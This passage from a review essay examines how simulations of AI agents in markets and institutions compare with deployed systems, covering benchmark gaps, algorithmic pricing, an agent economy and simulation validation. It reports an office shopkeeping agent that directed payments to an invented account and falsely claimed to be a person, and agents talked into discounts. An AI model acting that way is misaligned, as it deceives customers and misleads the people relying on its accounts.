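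Reasoning makes up about 26% of the weight across the 13 benchmarks, but 18% of customers' needs at the start. Communication makes up about 17% of the benchmark weight and 27% of those needs. Dave and colleagues chose both sets of weights. They also fixed developers' research emphasis at 80% on what benchmarks seem to reward and 20% on what customers seem to need. These settings make a gap almost certain, so finding one reveals little. The model is more informative about what happens when the evaluator tries to close the gap.

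### Private tests

Evaluators often keep some or all of a benchmark's questions private because developers can prepare for questions they can see. Dave and colleagues compared runs in which all 13 benchmarks were public with runs in which all were private. When language models made the decisions, private tests narrowed the gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap widened on the same three with all ten seeds.

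The reason is that a private test may reward a slightly different mix of abilities from the public one. If $\mathbf{c}$ lists a model's abilities, and $\mathbf{w}$ the weights, then the score and the gap both change by approximately

$$\mathbf{c}\cdot(\mathbf{w}_{\text{private}}-\mathbf{w}_{\text{public}})$$

The public clinical test depends mainly on medical knowledge. The private version gives less weight to knowledge and more to reasoning, in which the simulated models are stronger. If 10% of the weight moves from an ability at 0.5 to one at 0.7, the score rises by 0.02, although the model is no more useful to a hospital. In an advanced mathematics test, the same kind of change takes weight away from reasoning, so the score falls and the gap narrows.

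Results from private tests also come out less often, but this didn't explain the pattern. When Dave and colleagues kept the weights the same and changed only the reporting, each benchmark's gap widened in 40–70% of seeds, as expected by chance.

In this simulation, privacy mostly changes the scores and hardly affects the AI models. In the rule-based runs, at least 93% of the change came from scoring the same abilities differently. When the gap narrows, customers therefore get a more accurate score but not a better product.

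The choices that Dave and colleagues made by hand affect which benchmarks' gaps widen. When the evaluator started with an additional test of expert knowledge, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the rule-based runs. Measuring satisfaction only among customers who care most about safety reversed the result for four of the 13 benchmarks. Dave and colleagues also don't know whether any real private benchmark shifts weight in this way. An evaluator could check before hiding its questions by testing whether the public and private versions rank the same models differently and, if so, which abilities account for the difference.

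### Why the model runs in two versions

Language models control the developers, funders and regulator in one version of the simulation, and fixed rules control them in the other. In both versions, rules control the customers, the media and the scoring.

The rule-based version needs little enough compute to run with 50 seeds per condition, so it gives better estimates of how often a result occurs. It also shows what happens without strategic reasoning, because its developers, unlike those played by language models, can't tell whether a benchmark is public or private. In the private runs, several of the language-model developers wrote that flat scores were no reason for alarm, because results from recent investments would appear only after the reporting delay.

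The two versions agreed on the direction of the change for 12 of the 13 benchmarks, so the language models' reasoning probably doesn't cause the main result. Runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 also gave results similar to those of the main runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But this agreement can't show that the scoring is realistic, because all the runs use the same scoring rules.

The rule-based and language-model versions are also useful when they disagree. Dave and colleagues let the evaluator sell developers extra attempts at a benchmark and early access to new benchmarks. The market became more concentrated in the rule-based runs but less concentrated in the language-model runs. There were only two pairs of language-model runs, and the rule-based effect could also be chance, so the disagreement is only a reason to run more simulations. In both language-model pairs, selling access widened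 the average gap.

The simulation provides little evidence about whether regulation works, because removing the regulator had either small effects or effects that changed direction between runs. Removing incidents had a clearer effect. The leading developer ended with 78–82% of the market without incidents, compared with 59–74% with them, because occasional failures gave customers a reason to leave.

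### Regulation as a game

Game theorists study regulation with far simpler models, in which each participant has a few possible actions and a payoff that depends on what everyone does. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that have worked well for others. Users decide whether to trust an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to do their job well.

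Suppose safe development costs a developer 1 unit, and a careful regulator fines unsafe developers 3 units. If a share $r$ of regulators is careful, an unsafe developer pays an average fine of $3r$, so safe development is cheaper only when $r$ is above one-third. But careful inspection also costs the regulator, say, 0.5 units. Regulators who skip it do better, and others copy them until $r$ falls below one-third. Developers then stop investing in safety. Paying careful regulators a bonus of more than 0.5 units reverses this.

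*Trust AI Regulation?* uses invented numbers. It finds that rewarding good regulators can support both safe development and trust, as long as the AI system is not too risky to use. Having users trust AI only when regulators are effective also leads to safe development, if regulation is not too expensive.

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) reports almost the opposite when language models play the same three roles and are told the payoffs. Developers and regulators tended to behave worse when users trusted them only conditionally than when users trusted them fully.

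One possible reason is that the two methods represent learning differently. In the evolutionary game, a developer that loses wary customers earns less, so others stop copying it. A language model may instead treat users' caution as a sign that the other players won't cooperate. Researchers could test this by changing how the prompt describes users and by running the game long enough for developers to lose customers. Until then, the language-model result is weak evidence that governments should encourage full trust, especially since users who trust everyone give developers no reason to be safe.

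*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who can investigate developers, and so act as a kind of informal regulator. It also compares the predictions of game theory with the behavior of four language-model agents. Making this comparison within one study is a good way to find out which conclusions depend on the method.

### Exercises played by people

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which people play out the future of AI with cards and dice. Academics have been developing it since 2019, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. It reports that races between AI developers were destabilizing, that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that company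 and national interests were hard to reconcile.

Axios overstates the case when it writes that the project "validates" the fear that competition will lead to reckless use of unsafe technology. The designers decide what players can do and how quickly AI advances, so the rules may be partly responsible for a race. The facilitators' impressions are also harder to check than a program's output, and nobody can replay the same game with the same people after changing one decision.

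People can do things that a modeler hasn't thought of. They misunderstand one another, make side deals, hold grudges, and argue about what the rules allow. A skilled facilitator can allow an unexpected move and work out its consequences, while a program usually has to reject it.

| Method | What it is best at discovering | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Game theory | The exact conditions under which an incentive stops working | Actions and differences between participants that the equations leave out |
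| Rule-based simulation | How often a failure occurs when many different participants interact | Responses that need interpretation or a new strategy |
| Simulation with language models | How participants might react to news, labels and arguments | Human reactions that the language model doesn't share |
| Exercise played by people | Unexpected moves, misunderstandings and bargains | How often they would occur, and what caused them |

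Researchers could use these methods in sequence. Suppose someone playing a developer offers the regulator early access to a new model in return for postponing an audit. The regulator in Dave and colleagues' simulation could not accept, because such a deal is not one of its possible actions. A modeler could add the deal, run the simulation with and without it under many seeds, and check whether it leads to more incidents. The modeler could then use a simple game to work out how large a penalty would make such deals unattractive to both sides.

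## Whether simulated failures appear in deployed systems

A simulated failure is only a possibility until someone observes it in a working institution. Pricing software offers the best test so far. German petrol stations have to report every price change within a minute, so researchers could check whether real sellers keep prices high and quickly punish price cuts, as the simulated sellers did in Calvano and colleagues' study.

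### Pricing software at German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines how gas stations' margins in Germany changed after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. The margin is the pump price minus taxes and the wholesale price, and averages about 8 cents per liter. The data cover prices at about 16,000 stations from 2016 to 2018 but don't identify which stations used the software.

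They therefore looked for abrupt changes in stations' behavior. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, describe four markers: how often a station changes its price, how fast it reacts to competitors, how strongly it responds to crude oil prices, and how strongly it responds to local weather. A station counts as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

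Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a well-managed station may be more likely both to buy software and to earn more. The researchers instead predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may subsidize the software, but it is unlikely to do so because of conditions at one station. But if a brand changed its pricing policy everywhere without buying software, its stations could still look like adopters.

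Adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, and by much more at stations with competitors than at those without. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% when every station adopted, but did not rise when only some did. In a 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues used three markers to identify adopters and estimated an average increase of 9%, so the average depends on how one identifies adopters. Their estimate for two-station markets where both adopted was 38%, close to the final estimate. But there were only about 100 such markets, and the 95% confidence interval ran from roughly 0.8 to 5.6 cents per liter.

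### Comparing the stations with the simulation

Much of the behavior the draft also reports, from after both stations had adopted, resembles the simulation. The probability that a station answered a competitor's price cut with its own within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points. The station that was usually more expensive undercut the cheaper one on about 10% of days in markets without adopters, but almost never after both adopted. Margins did not clearly increase in the first six months but were 3.9 cents higher after a year.

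In the simulation, both algorithms return to the high price after a punishment. But real stations became no more likely to follow a competitor's price increase, so the study doesn't explain how prices go back up.

The timing also matches only loosely. Assad and colleagues point out that simulated profits barely changed for the first 500,000 periods, which they equate to at least a year by assuming that each period lasts a few minutes. But the stations that began changing prices more often did so only about nine times a day. If each change counts as one period, a year has about 3,300 periods, and 500,000 would take about 150 years. Commercial software starts with past data, so the stations' software may have learned to avoid competition, but probably not in the way the simulated algorithms did.

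Nobody outside the industry knows which software the stations used. A German trade magazine reported that the Danish company a2i Systems offered its product in Germany, but the company told the researchers that it had never been active there. Harrington (2024) nevertheless writes that German stations widely adopted a2i's software. The published description of that software includes neither Q-learning nor experiments with random prices, both central to the simulation.

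### Other explanations for the higher margins

If software raises margins just by predicting demand better, it should also help stations that have no competitors. In the draft, margins at these stations rose by 0.3 cents, which is indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.9 cents at stations with competitors. But the first estimate is so imprecise that the true increase could also be 0.9 cents. The difference between full and partial adoption in small markets is better evidence that competition weakened.

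Margins rose over time, which is evidence against another explanation, that the algorithms were bad at competing. If they had been, margins would have started high and fallen as the software improved.

The most serious alternative explanation is speed. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows that fast, automatic responses can raise prices without the strategies economists usually call collusion. If one firm has faster technology, all firms can charge more. Assad and colleagues tested this and found evidence against it, because when only one of two stations adopted a pricing algorithm, the other's margins did not change. But in Brown and MacKay's model, prices can also reach collusive levels when every firm has fast algorithms, which fits the German pattern about as well as learned punishment does.

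Competing stations may also have bought software from the same supplier, which could use data from both. Higher prices that arose this way would be a different failure from the simulated one, in which each seller's own algorithm learns separately. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) cites research linking shared rental-pricing software to higher rents in the United States.

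The petrol study is therefore good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, but weaker evidence that it does so by the simulated mechanism. The difference matters for regulation because a rule against sharing data with a common supplier would do little about algorithms that learn separately. Less frequent price changes might not help either. Since April 2026, German stations may raise prices only once a day (Rengier and Preetz, 2026, *Tackling High Fuel Prices*). *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* estimates that gasoline margins rose by 5–6 cents per liter around the date of the change. The comparison covers only a few weeks in a period of high fuel prices, so the rule may not be the whole cause.

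### A working economy of AI agents

In October 2026, a public platform called AITRAP opened with 22 AI agents, each running on a different language model. The agents earn credits by adding steps to shared chains of reasoning. For *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy*, Lei and Lei (2026) took ten snapshots of the platform over nine days. By the end, it held about 96,000 steps. They measured how the platform paid rewards, how concentrated activity was, and how many events occurred per step.

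The platform had announced a "tenfold" reward for extending a chain that was already at least four steps deep. The actual reward was a bonus of 180 credits on top of the basic 100, and the code paid it only under four conditions, including that the agent be the first to build on another agent's step. Yet of the 354 extensions that met all four conditions, only 36 earned the bonus.

The announcement didn't mention that another agent also had to build on the new step, and this requirement accounted for most of the difference. None of the 301 extensions that lacked such a follow-up earned the bonus, compared with 36 of the 53 that had one. Lei and Lei could not fully explain why the other 17 didn't earn it.

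A simulation that paid the bonus whenever the four conditions held would have paid 63,720 credits for these extensions, while the platform paid 6,480. The simulation would also give agents different incentives, because they could profit just by being first, whereas on the real platform they also have to write something that others want to continue.

The rules page was another source of error because it still listed the old rewards after the platform changed them on October 21. From late November, the platform credited 100 for every type of step, while the page still listed amounts that varied by type. A simulation of the design would normally miss these errors, because the modeler writes a rule once and the program applies it.

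Lei and Lei conclude that simulation alone could not have revealed the properties they found, which seems too strong for one of them. If an agent extends its own step, it takes the position of first extender, and nobody can earn the bonus for that step afterward. This follows from the four conditions, so a simulation built from the code could reveal it if some agents extended their own work. Modelers could also simulate the other departures by showing agents one set of rules and paying them by another.

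The remaining findings are harder to interpret. The four most active agents' share of activity fell from 97.2% to 49.4%, while the top ten kept at least 92% in the later snapshots. But within two days the platform had changed its taxes, its rewards and how some agents chose actions, so nobody can tell which change was responsible. Events per step fell by 4%, perhaps only because many steps were new. One step that later earned the bonus predated the bonus announcement by 40 hours, but Lei and Lei don't know when the platform paid the bonus.

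Lei Zhenbing, the first author, created the platform, and the archive contains only some of the snapshots. The study shows that announced and actual rules can differ in a working agent economy, but one platform over nine days can't show how often they do.

### A real shop and a real market

Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI, built a simulated vending business called Vending-Bench. To see how the simulated results would carry over to a real business, it worked with the AI company Anthropic to put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office in 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent chose products, set prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system, while people restocked the shelves.

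It lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost, and customers talked it into discounts and free items. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, it only promised to consider the request. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. It also spent a night and a morning insisting that it was a person and would make deliveries in a blue blazer.

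In a second phase, Anthropic gave the agent new instructions and tools. It became much better at ordinary business, but some staff could still exploit its tendency to please people. Anthropic also appointed another AI agent to manage it as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. The new manager may not have caused these declines, because the tools had changed too.

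Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents as both buyers and sellers. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents bargained in ordinary language without asking the employees for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Opus 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. But employees exchanged goods only after one run, in which every agent used Opus, so the comparison between models comes from simulated sales, although the people, possessions and wishes were real.

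Anthropic reports that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage and rated their deals as equally fair. But of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 17 preferred the result with Opus and 11 the result with Haiku. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time, so the sample is too small to show whether people noticed.

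As in Magentic Marketplace, language models in these trials negotiate in free text and complete sales on their own. Agents in both could also be exploited through persuasion. Customers talked the shopkeeper into discounts, and false claims misled some of the simulated buyers. But Project Deal could not test the bias toward the first proposal, because the program chose at random which agent acted next and a faster agent gained no advantage. Anthropic also says that it didn't make this market especially competitive or adversarial, whereas real sellers would have more reason to look for weaknesses.

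### Sorting the cases

| Failure | Evidence outside the simulation |
|---|---|
| **Simulated first, then observed** | |
| Prices rise when competing sellers all use pricing software | Higher margins at German petrol stations, with an uncertain mechanism |
| Smaller price steps encourage traders to step ahead of others' orders | More such trading reported on NASDAQ after 2001 |
| **Simulated, not observed** | |
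| AI traders crash a share price after a false headline | No documented case |
| Buying agents take the first offer, so speed beats quality | No test in a real market |
| Displaced workers crowd into a few related occupations | No data that follow the workers |
| **Observed, apparently not simulated first** | |
| A platform pays agents by rules that differ from the announced ones | AITRAP |
| An agent buys something its owner already has | One snowboard in Project Deal |
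| A shopkeeping agent tells customers to pay into an invented account | Project Vend |

The pricing case belongs in the first group because by 2008, well before the German software became widespread, researchers had simulated learning algorithms that cooperate. Calvano and colleagues published their more detailed mechanism in 2020, after the stations had adopted the software but in time to guide the tests.

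A simulated failure may remain unobserved because the simulation is wrong, because the conditions for it haven't occurred, or because nobody has measured it. Only the first reason counts against the simulation. The conditions for an AI-driven crash may not exist yet, since trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work. If a crash did happen, investigators might struggle to identify its cause. Some agents already trade with real money, but Ren and colleagues found no study that records everything needed to reconstruct even one of an agent's decisions. Fofanah's simulation comes closest to being contradicted, because it produced a wave of layoffs under cheap AI that doesn't appear in employment data through 2026.

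The failures in the last group come from things that modelers usually take for granted when they simulate a market. In Magentic Marketplace, each customer has an exact list of wants, and payment is a built-in action. An agent there can't misunderstand a ten-minute interview or invent a bank account unless modelers think to add those possibilities.

### The missing count

People remember the petrol station and NASDAQ cases because the simulated failures appeared in deployed systems. Nobody seems to have counted how many simulated failures did not appear. Lei and Lei note that research on agent-based economies rarely compares simulations with deployed systems, so there would be little data for such a count.

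Without that count, a few successes are weak evidence. Suppose researchers publish 100 simulated failures, and each has a 5% chance of appearing within ten years, whether or not the simulation is any good. On average, five will appear. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

Even useless simulations would almost certainly produce a success that people could cite. Vague descriptions make such successes more common, because "prices will be too high" will match something in most markets. A description such as "margins will rise only where every seller adopts the software" is specific enough to be proved wrong.

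Failures are also easier to find in some deployed systems than in others. Assad and colleagues could test the simulation because Germany publishes petrol prices, but few companies publish what their hiring or purchasing agents do. Companies also choose which failures to reveal. A company may talk about a duplicate snowboard because it makes a good story, but never disclose a costly mistake with a client's money. The list of failures that nobody simulated is therefore probably incomplete too.

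A warning can also prevent the failure it describes. If a broker reads Wang and Saxena's results and freezes its agents' orders after sharp falls, the crash may never happen. Someone who only counted how many simulated failures later occurred would call this a false alarm, even though the simulation was useful.

A fair count would start with a list, made in advance, that gives the conditions for each failure and a measurable sign of it. Suppose the list has 60 failures. Ten years later, the conditions for 20 of them have occurred without anyone adding a safeguard. Usable data exist for 12 of those 20, and five of the 12 have appeared. The success rate is 5 out of 12, or 42%, rather than 5 out of 60, or 8%. Researchers would also need to check similar institutions where the conditions did not occur. If the same failures appear there as often, the simulations haven't identified what causes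 them.

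## What validation an exploratory simulation needs

An official who has to choose a safeguard this year can't wait a decade to see which simulated failures occur, so they have to judge the simulation by other evidence. The amount of evidence needed depends on what the researchers claim.

Take an invented case. An ombudsman settles customers' complaints against banks. The complaint form takes an hour to fill in, which discourages many people. Researchers simulate what happens when AI agents fill it in for customers, and urgent cases, such as frozen accounts, start to wait for months. The researchers could draw three conclusions:

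- Once agents file complaints, urgent cases could wait more than six months.
- Urgent cases wait because agents mark ordinary complaints as urgent, and staff can't tell them apart.
- A refundable deposit of $20 per complaint would keep the wait for urgent cases under a month.

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls such claims exploratory probes, mechanism claims and policy claims, and argues that each needs stronger evidence than the one before. The first conclusion needs only one realistic set of conditions under which the delay occurs. The second also requires the researchers to rule out other explanations, such as the sheer number of complaints. The third depends on how real customers would respond to a deposit, and if it is wrong, the deposit could stop people without $20 to spare from complaining.

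### Sargent's framework

Many modelers start from the framework in Sargent (2012), *Verification and validation of simulation models*. It has four parts.

| Part | What the modeler checks | Example from the ombudsman model |
|---|---|---|
| Data validity | The data are adequate and correct | Records of past waits include cases that customers withdrew |
| Conceptual validity | The assumptions are reasonable for the purpose | Staff really do take urgent cases first |
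| Verification | The program does what its designers intended | A case marked urgent moves ahead of ordinary ones |
| Operational validity | The output is accurate enough for the purpose | Simulated waits are close enough to real ones |

Sargent asks modelers to set a limit on acceptable error before they build the model, or very soon after they start, because without one nobody can judge whether the model is accurate enough. An error of three weeks hardly matters for a claim about six-month waits, but it is too large to support the claim that a deposit keeps waits under a month.

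Some checks need no data from the real system. Sargent suggests testing the program on extreme cases where the right answer is obvious. If 120 complaints arrive each week and staff can settle 100, the backlog grows by 20 a week. After 26 weeks it is 520 cases, or more than five weeks' work. A program that reports a smaller backlog has a bug. But a program that passes this check may still be wrong about how many complaints agents would file.

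When real data exist, modelers can compare them statistically with the simulation's output. Sargent distinguishes the model builder's risk of having a valid model rejected from the model user's risk of accepting an invalid one, which must be kept small. With few data, a test rarely detects even a large error, so a result of "no significant difference" may only mean that the researchers had too little data.

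### What the standard tests can prove

A common test is whether a simulation reproduces a known pattern. How much a match proves depends on how often wrong models would match too:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{match})}=\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

Modelers learn most from testing a model against a pattern that rival explanations are unlikely to produce. Suppose real waits get longer every January, and 90% of models with the right mechanism reproduce this. If 80% of models with a wrong mechanism also reproduce it, a match multiplies the odds that a model has the right mechanism by only about 1.1. If just 10% of the wrong ones do, a match multiplies those odds by 9.

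Data that played no part in building the model are harder to predict. Sargent recommends setting aside part of the historical record as a test, or forecasting events before they happen. The data set aside work as a test only once, because modelers who adjust the model after a poor result and try again are calibrating it to those data as well. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, report that groundwater models almost always need such adjustments. They also cite a review of five studies that compared earlier forecasts with what later happened, which found that none of the models had predicted accurately. Even a good forecast doesn't show that a model has the right mechanism, since the Austrian models forecast fairly well with very different rules of behavior.

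Another test is independent re-implementation, in which a second team rewrites the program from the published description. If the results agree, the first team's bugs and unreported choices probably did not cause them. According to Larooij and Törnberg, researchers who tried to replicate older agent-based models almost never succeeded. Even a faithful copy shares the original's assumptions, so agreement is no evidence that those are right. Di Domenico and colleagues learned more from rebuilding the Austrian model because they also changed its size and its rules.

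Global sensitivity analysis varies all the uncertain inputs together. Changing one input at a time can miss a failure that needs two conditions at once. Suppose the long delay in the ombudsman model occurs only when agents mark ordinary complaints as urgent and staff have to read every urgent complaint in full before downgrading it. An analyst who starts with neither condition and adds either one alone sees no effect.

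If the analyst instead samples all four combinations equally, a quarter of the runs fail, and the variance of $Y$ is $\tfrac14\times\tfrac34=\tfrac{3}{16}$. The failure rate is one-half when $A=1$ and zero when $A=0$, and the variance of these two averages is $\tfrac{1}{16}$. The share of the variance due to $A$ alone is therefore

$$S_A=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(E[Y\mid A])}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}=\frac{1/16}{3/16}=\frac13$$

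The share due to $B$ alone is also a third, and the remaining third comes from the combination. The analysis shows which assumptions matter within the ranges the analyst chose, but not whether those assumptions are true. Sargent advises modelers to measure the sensitive inputs accurately before anyone uses the model.

### Why no test can prove a model true

Oreskes and colleagues argue that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true, however many tests it passes. They call such a proof "verification", a much stricter meaning than checking a program. Proof is possible in mathematics because a mathematical system is closed, with everything relevant in its premises. A groundwater model is open because it depends on inputs nobody fully knows and on events outside it.

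In their example, a writer promises to stay home and revise an article if it rains. It rains, but a visitor finds that the writer isn't home. The promise looks false until the visitor learns that the writer left because their mother died. In the same way, a model can fail a test because of something its theory never covered. Another day, the visitor finds the writer at home revising and concludes that it must be raining, but the writer may have decided to work on a sunny day. Concluding that a model is right because its prediction came true is the same mistake, which logicians call affirming the consequent.

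Two errors can also cancel out. If the ombudsman model has 20% too many complaints and staff who work 20% too fast, its backlog will match the real one. But it will overstate by 20% how many complaints ten extra staff could handle, and the ombudsman could not detect this error by comparing the backlogs.

Oreskes and colleagues accept that successful predictions make a model more probable, especially when they are numerous and varied. They think models are most useful for guiding further research and challenging accepted ideas. Rykiel (1996) found that ecologists' statements about validation were often incompatible. Some called it essential, some called it impossible, and some said that tests can only show a model to be invalid.

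This dispute is partly about words, since Sargent asks only whether a model is accurate enough for one purpose. Oreskes and colleagues reply that somebody still has to decide what is accurate enough, and that the word "validated" implies truth, which is serious when policy depends on the model. Their argument weakens claims about which mechanism causes a failure more than claims that the failure is possible. If several models fit the data equally well, researchers can't tell which explanation is right, but each model still describes a way the failure could happen.

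### What counts as validation in studies with language models

In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents represent people who interact. Subjective evidence was the main evidence in 22 of the studies and the only evidence in 15. Typically, the researchers, paid raters or another language model judged whether the agents seemed believable, or the researchers argued that the outcome resembled a familiar social pattern. About half the studies made some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg regard as progress over older agent-based models. In an earlier version of the review, they also reported that most of the studies relied on a single run and that none did the sensitivity analysis it needed.

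One person classified all the studies, and the search dates from March 2025. The field has grown quickly since then. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) counted 4,200 Google Scholar results for "LLM social simulation" from the first three months of 2026, and reports that validation standards have not kept up.

Believable text is weak evidence that a simulation is valid. Untrained people are poor at recognizing AI text, and researchers can make the test easier to pass by showing participants one text at a time instead of an AI text beside a human one. In direct comparisons, language models write longer, more polite and more articulate replies than people do. A language model used as the judge may favor text like its own.

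The agents' text may also have little to do with the claim. To study a feed algorithm, researchers need agents that share posts and follow accounts as people do, however they write. In the ombudsman model, the number of customers who would let an agent complain for them matters a great deal, but a realistic complaint letter provides no evidence about it.

Familiar social patterns are a particularly poor test of language models, because a model's training data probably describe these patterns and the model may simply reproduce them. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing against experiments published after the model's training cutoff.

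Comparing agents with people can reveal differences that raters would miss. In OASIS, a social media simulator, the agents copied an initial like or dislike of a comment more strongly than people do. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) also tests simulated users against real users' behavior. But accurate agents don't guarantee an accurate simulation. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) warns that researchers often treat evidence for the agents as evidence for the whole model.

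### When the format of a prompt changes the outcome

Ye and colleagues' experiments show why that distinction matters. Their agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points. If both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The researchers ran each condition 30 times.

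Every agent's persona described a strategic player who wants to maximize its payoff. The personas differed only in format, which was a plain paragraph, a descriptive bulleted list or a table. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

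*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reported further results in October. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of decisions with the paragraph and 23.0% with the bulleted list. DeepSeek was somewhat less stable than the earlier figure suggests, since its two most different formats were 7.7 points apart. A researcher who used GPT-5.2 and happened to type a paragraph could have concluded that self-interested agents learn to cooperate, but would probably have concluded the opposite with a bulleted list.

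For GPT-5.2, the format had an average effect of 27 points when an agent played against simple fixed strategies, compared with 75 when two agents played each other. This may be because three of the four fixed opponents ignored what the agent did, while two language models can provoke each other into defecting. For DeepSeek, the effect was smaller when two agents played each other. Testing each agent separately therefore can't show how sensitive the group will be to the format.

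The other experiment simulated an echo chamber, a network in which people mostly interact with those who agree with them. For 15 rounds, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation could post, repost or reply. Placing like-minded agents slightly closer together at the start raised the share of interactions between agents on the same side from 46% to 54%, which changed the network from mostly mixed to mostly divided.

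In the October version, changing GPT-5.2's personas from bullet points to prose left the type of action the same in 99.7% of cases. But the agents chose the same post to respond to in only 55% of cases, and the final network was less divided. A researcher who checked only how often agents posted or replied would have missed both differences.

The two versions differ on some smaller effects. In the May version, showing agents more posts made GPT-5.2's network more divided, while the chance that an agent was active in a round made no clear difference. In the October version, it was the other way round. An audit's results can evidently be fragile too, so researchers should repeat it before deciding that a setting doesn't matter.

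### The audit and its cost

Ye and colleagues' audit varies a simulation's design choices at three levels. The agent level includes the language model, the persona and the memory. The interaction level covers who acts when, what they can see, and how any intervention reaches them. The system level covers the network, the institution's rules and the population. Separate tests keep the design fixed and change only how it is presented to the model, for example through the format, wording or order of instructions.

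Before running the tests, the researcher writes down the claim, the changes to try, and the criteria for deciding whether the claim holds under them. The researcher also notes which changes involve factors that should matter according to the theory behind the claim. For example, an echo chamber should depend on who knows whom, so sensitivity to the starting network shows where the claim applies. Bullet points play no part in theories of echo chambers, so sensitivity to them means that the result depends on the implementation. After the tests, the researcher classifies the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive.

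When the claim is only that a failure is possible, a failure that appears under one random seed in 20 may still be a real discovery, as it was in the simulated fishery. A failure that appears only when the prompt uses bullet points is much more suspect than one that appears only with certain seeds, because the seed represents luck in the simulated world and the prompt's format represents nothing in it.

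Critics object that full audits cost too much, but partial audits cost far less. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a modest simulation, in which 100 agents interact ten times per step for 100 steps, needs 100,000 calls to the language model. Those calls would have cost about $5 with a cheap OpenAI model in June 2025. Ye and colleagues' audit lists 13 kinds of choice. Testing two options for each, in every combination, would require $2^{13}=8{,}192$ versions and cost about $1.2 million at 30 runs each. Changing one choice at a time needs only 14 versions and about $2,100, but can miss effects that appear only when choices are combined. Running 400 randomly chosen combinations once each costs about $2,000 and can detect some of these effects, because the analyst compares large groups of runs.

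Ye and colleagues don't expect researchers to test every choice. They advise starting with the choices closest to the claimed mechanism, trying a wide range of alternatives, and using several families of language models before generalizing about AI agents. Agreement between models is still limited evidence about people, because different models can make the same mistake, as with the simulated traders. A claim based on a shared mistake can hold up under every change in the audit.

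### Simulated people who are too alike

A common error is that simulated people vary less than real ones. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) lists a lack of behavioral diversity among the concerns about language-model agents, and Dave and colleagues cite work by Wu and coauthors that documents it. A simulation that matches the human average can still miss failures that depend on extreme behavior.

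Suppose a bank has 100 depositors, and each withdraws their money once a certain number of others, their threshold, have done so. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first person withdraws without waiting for anyone, the second follows, and eventually all 100 withdraw. If a language model instead gives every depositor a threshold between 40 and 60, the average may still be 49.5, but nobody withdraws first, so the bank survives.

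Too little variety can also make a failure look worse. If 100 simulated investors all sell once a share has fallen by 5%, that fall triggers 100 sales at once. If their limits are spread evenly from 0.5% to 50%, it triggers only ten at first. Because the error can go in either direction, researchers can't correct for it by assuming that real failures will be milder or more severe. They can take the spread from human data, or widen it deliberately and see whether the result changes. Dave and colleagues avoided part of the problem because their simulated customers follow fixed rules, which let the researchers decide how much the customers varied.

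### The case for language-model agents

Ye and colleagues defend these simulations as a research method and cite a 2025 paper by Anthis and coauthors that calls them promising. They argue that all empirical methods are sensitive to researchers' choices, and that other fields have developed procedures to deal with this. They accept that evidence from simulated people is weaker than evidence from real ones, but think a claim that survives many changes deserves more weight than one that doesn't. *llms as behavioral study participants* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, begins with the worry that social scientists will overinterpret noise, but concludes that predicting what people will do is valuable enough to justify looking for a rigorous method.

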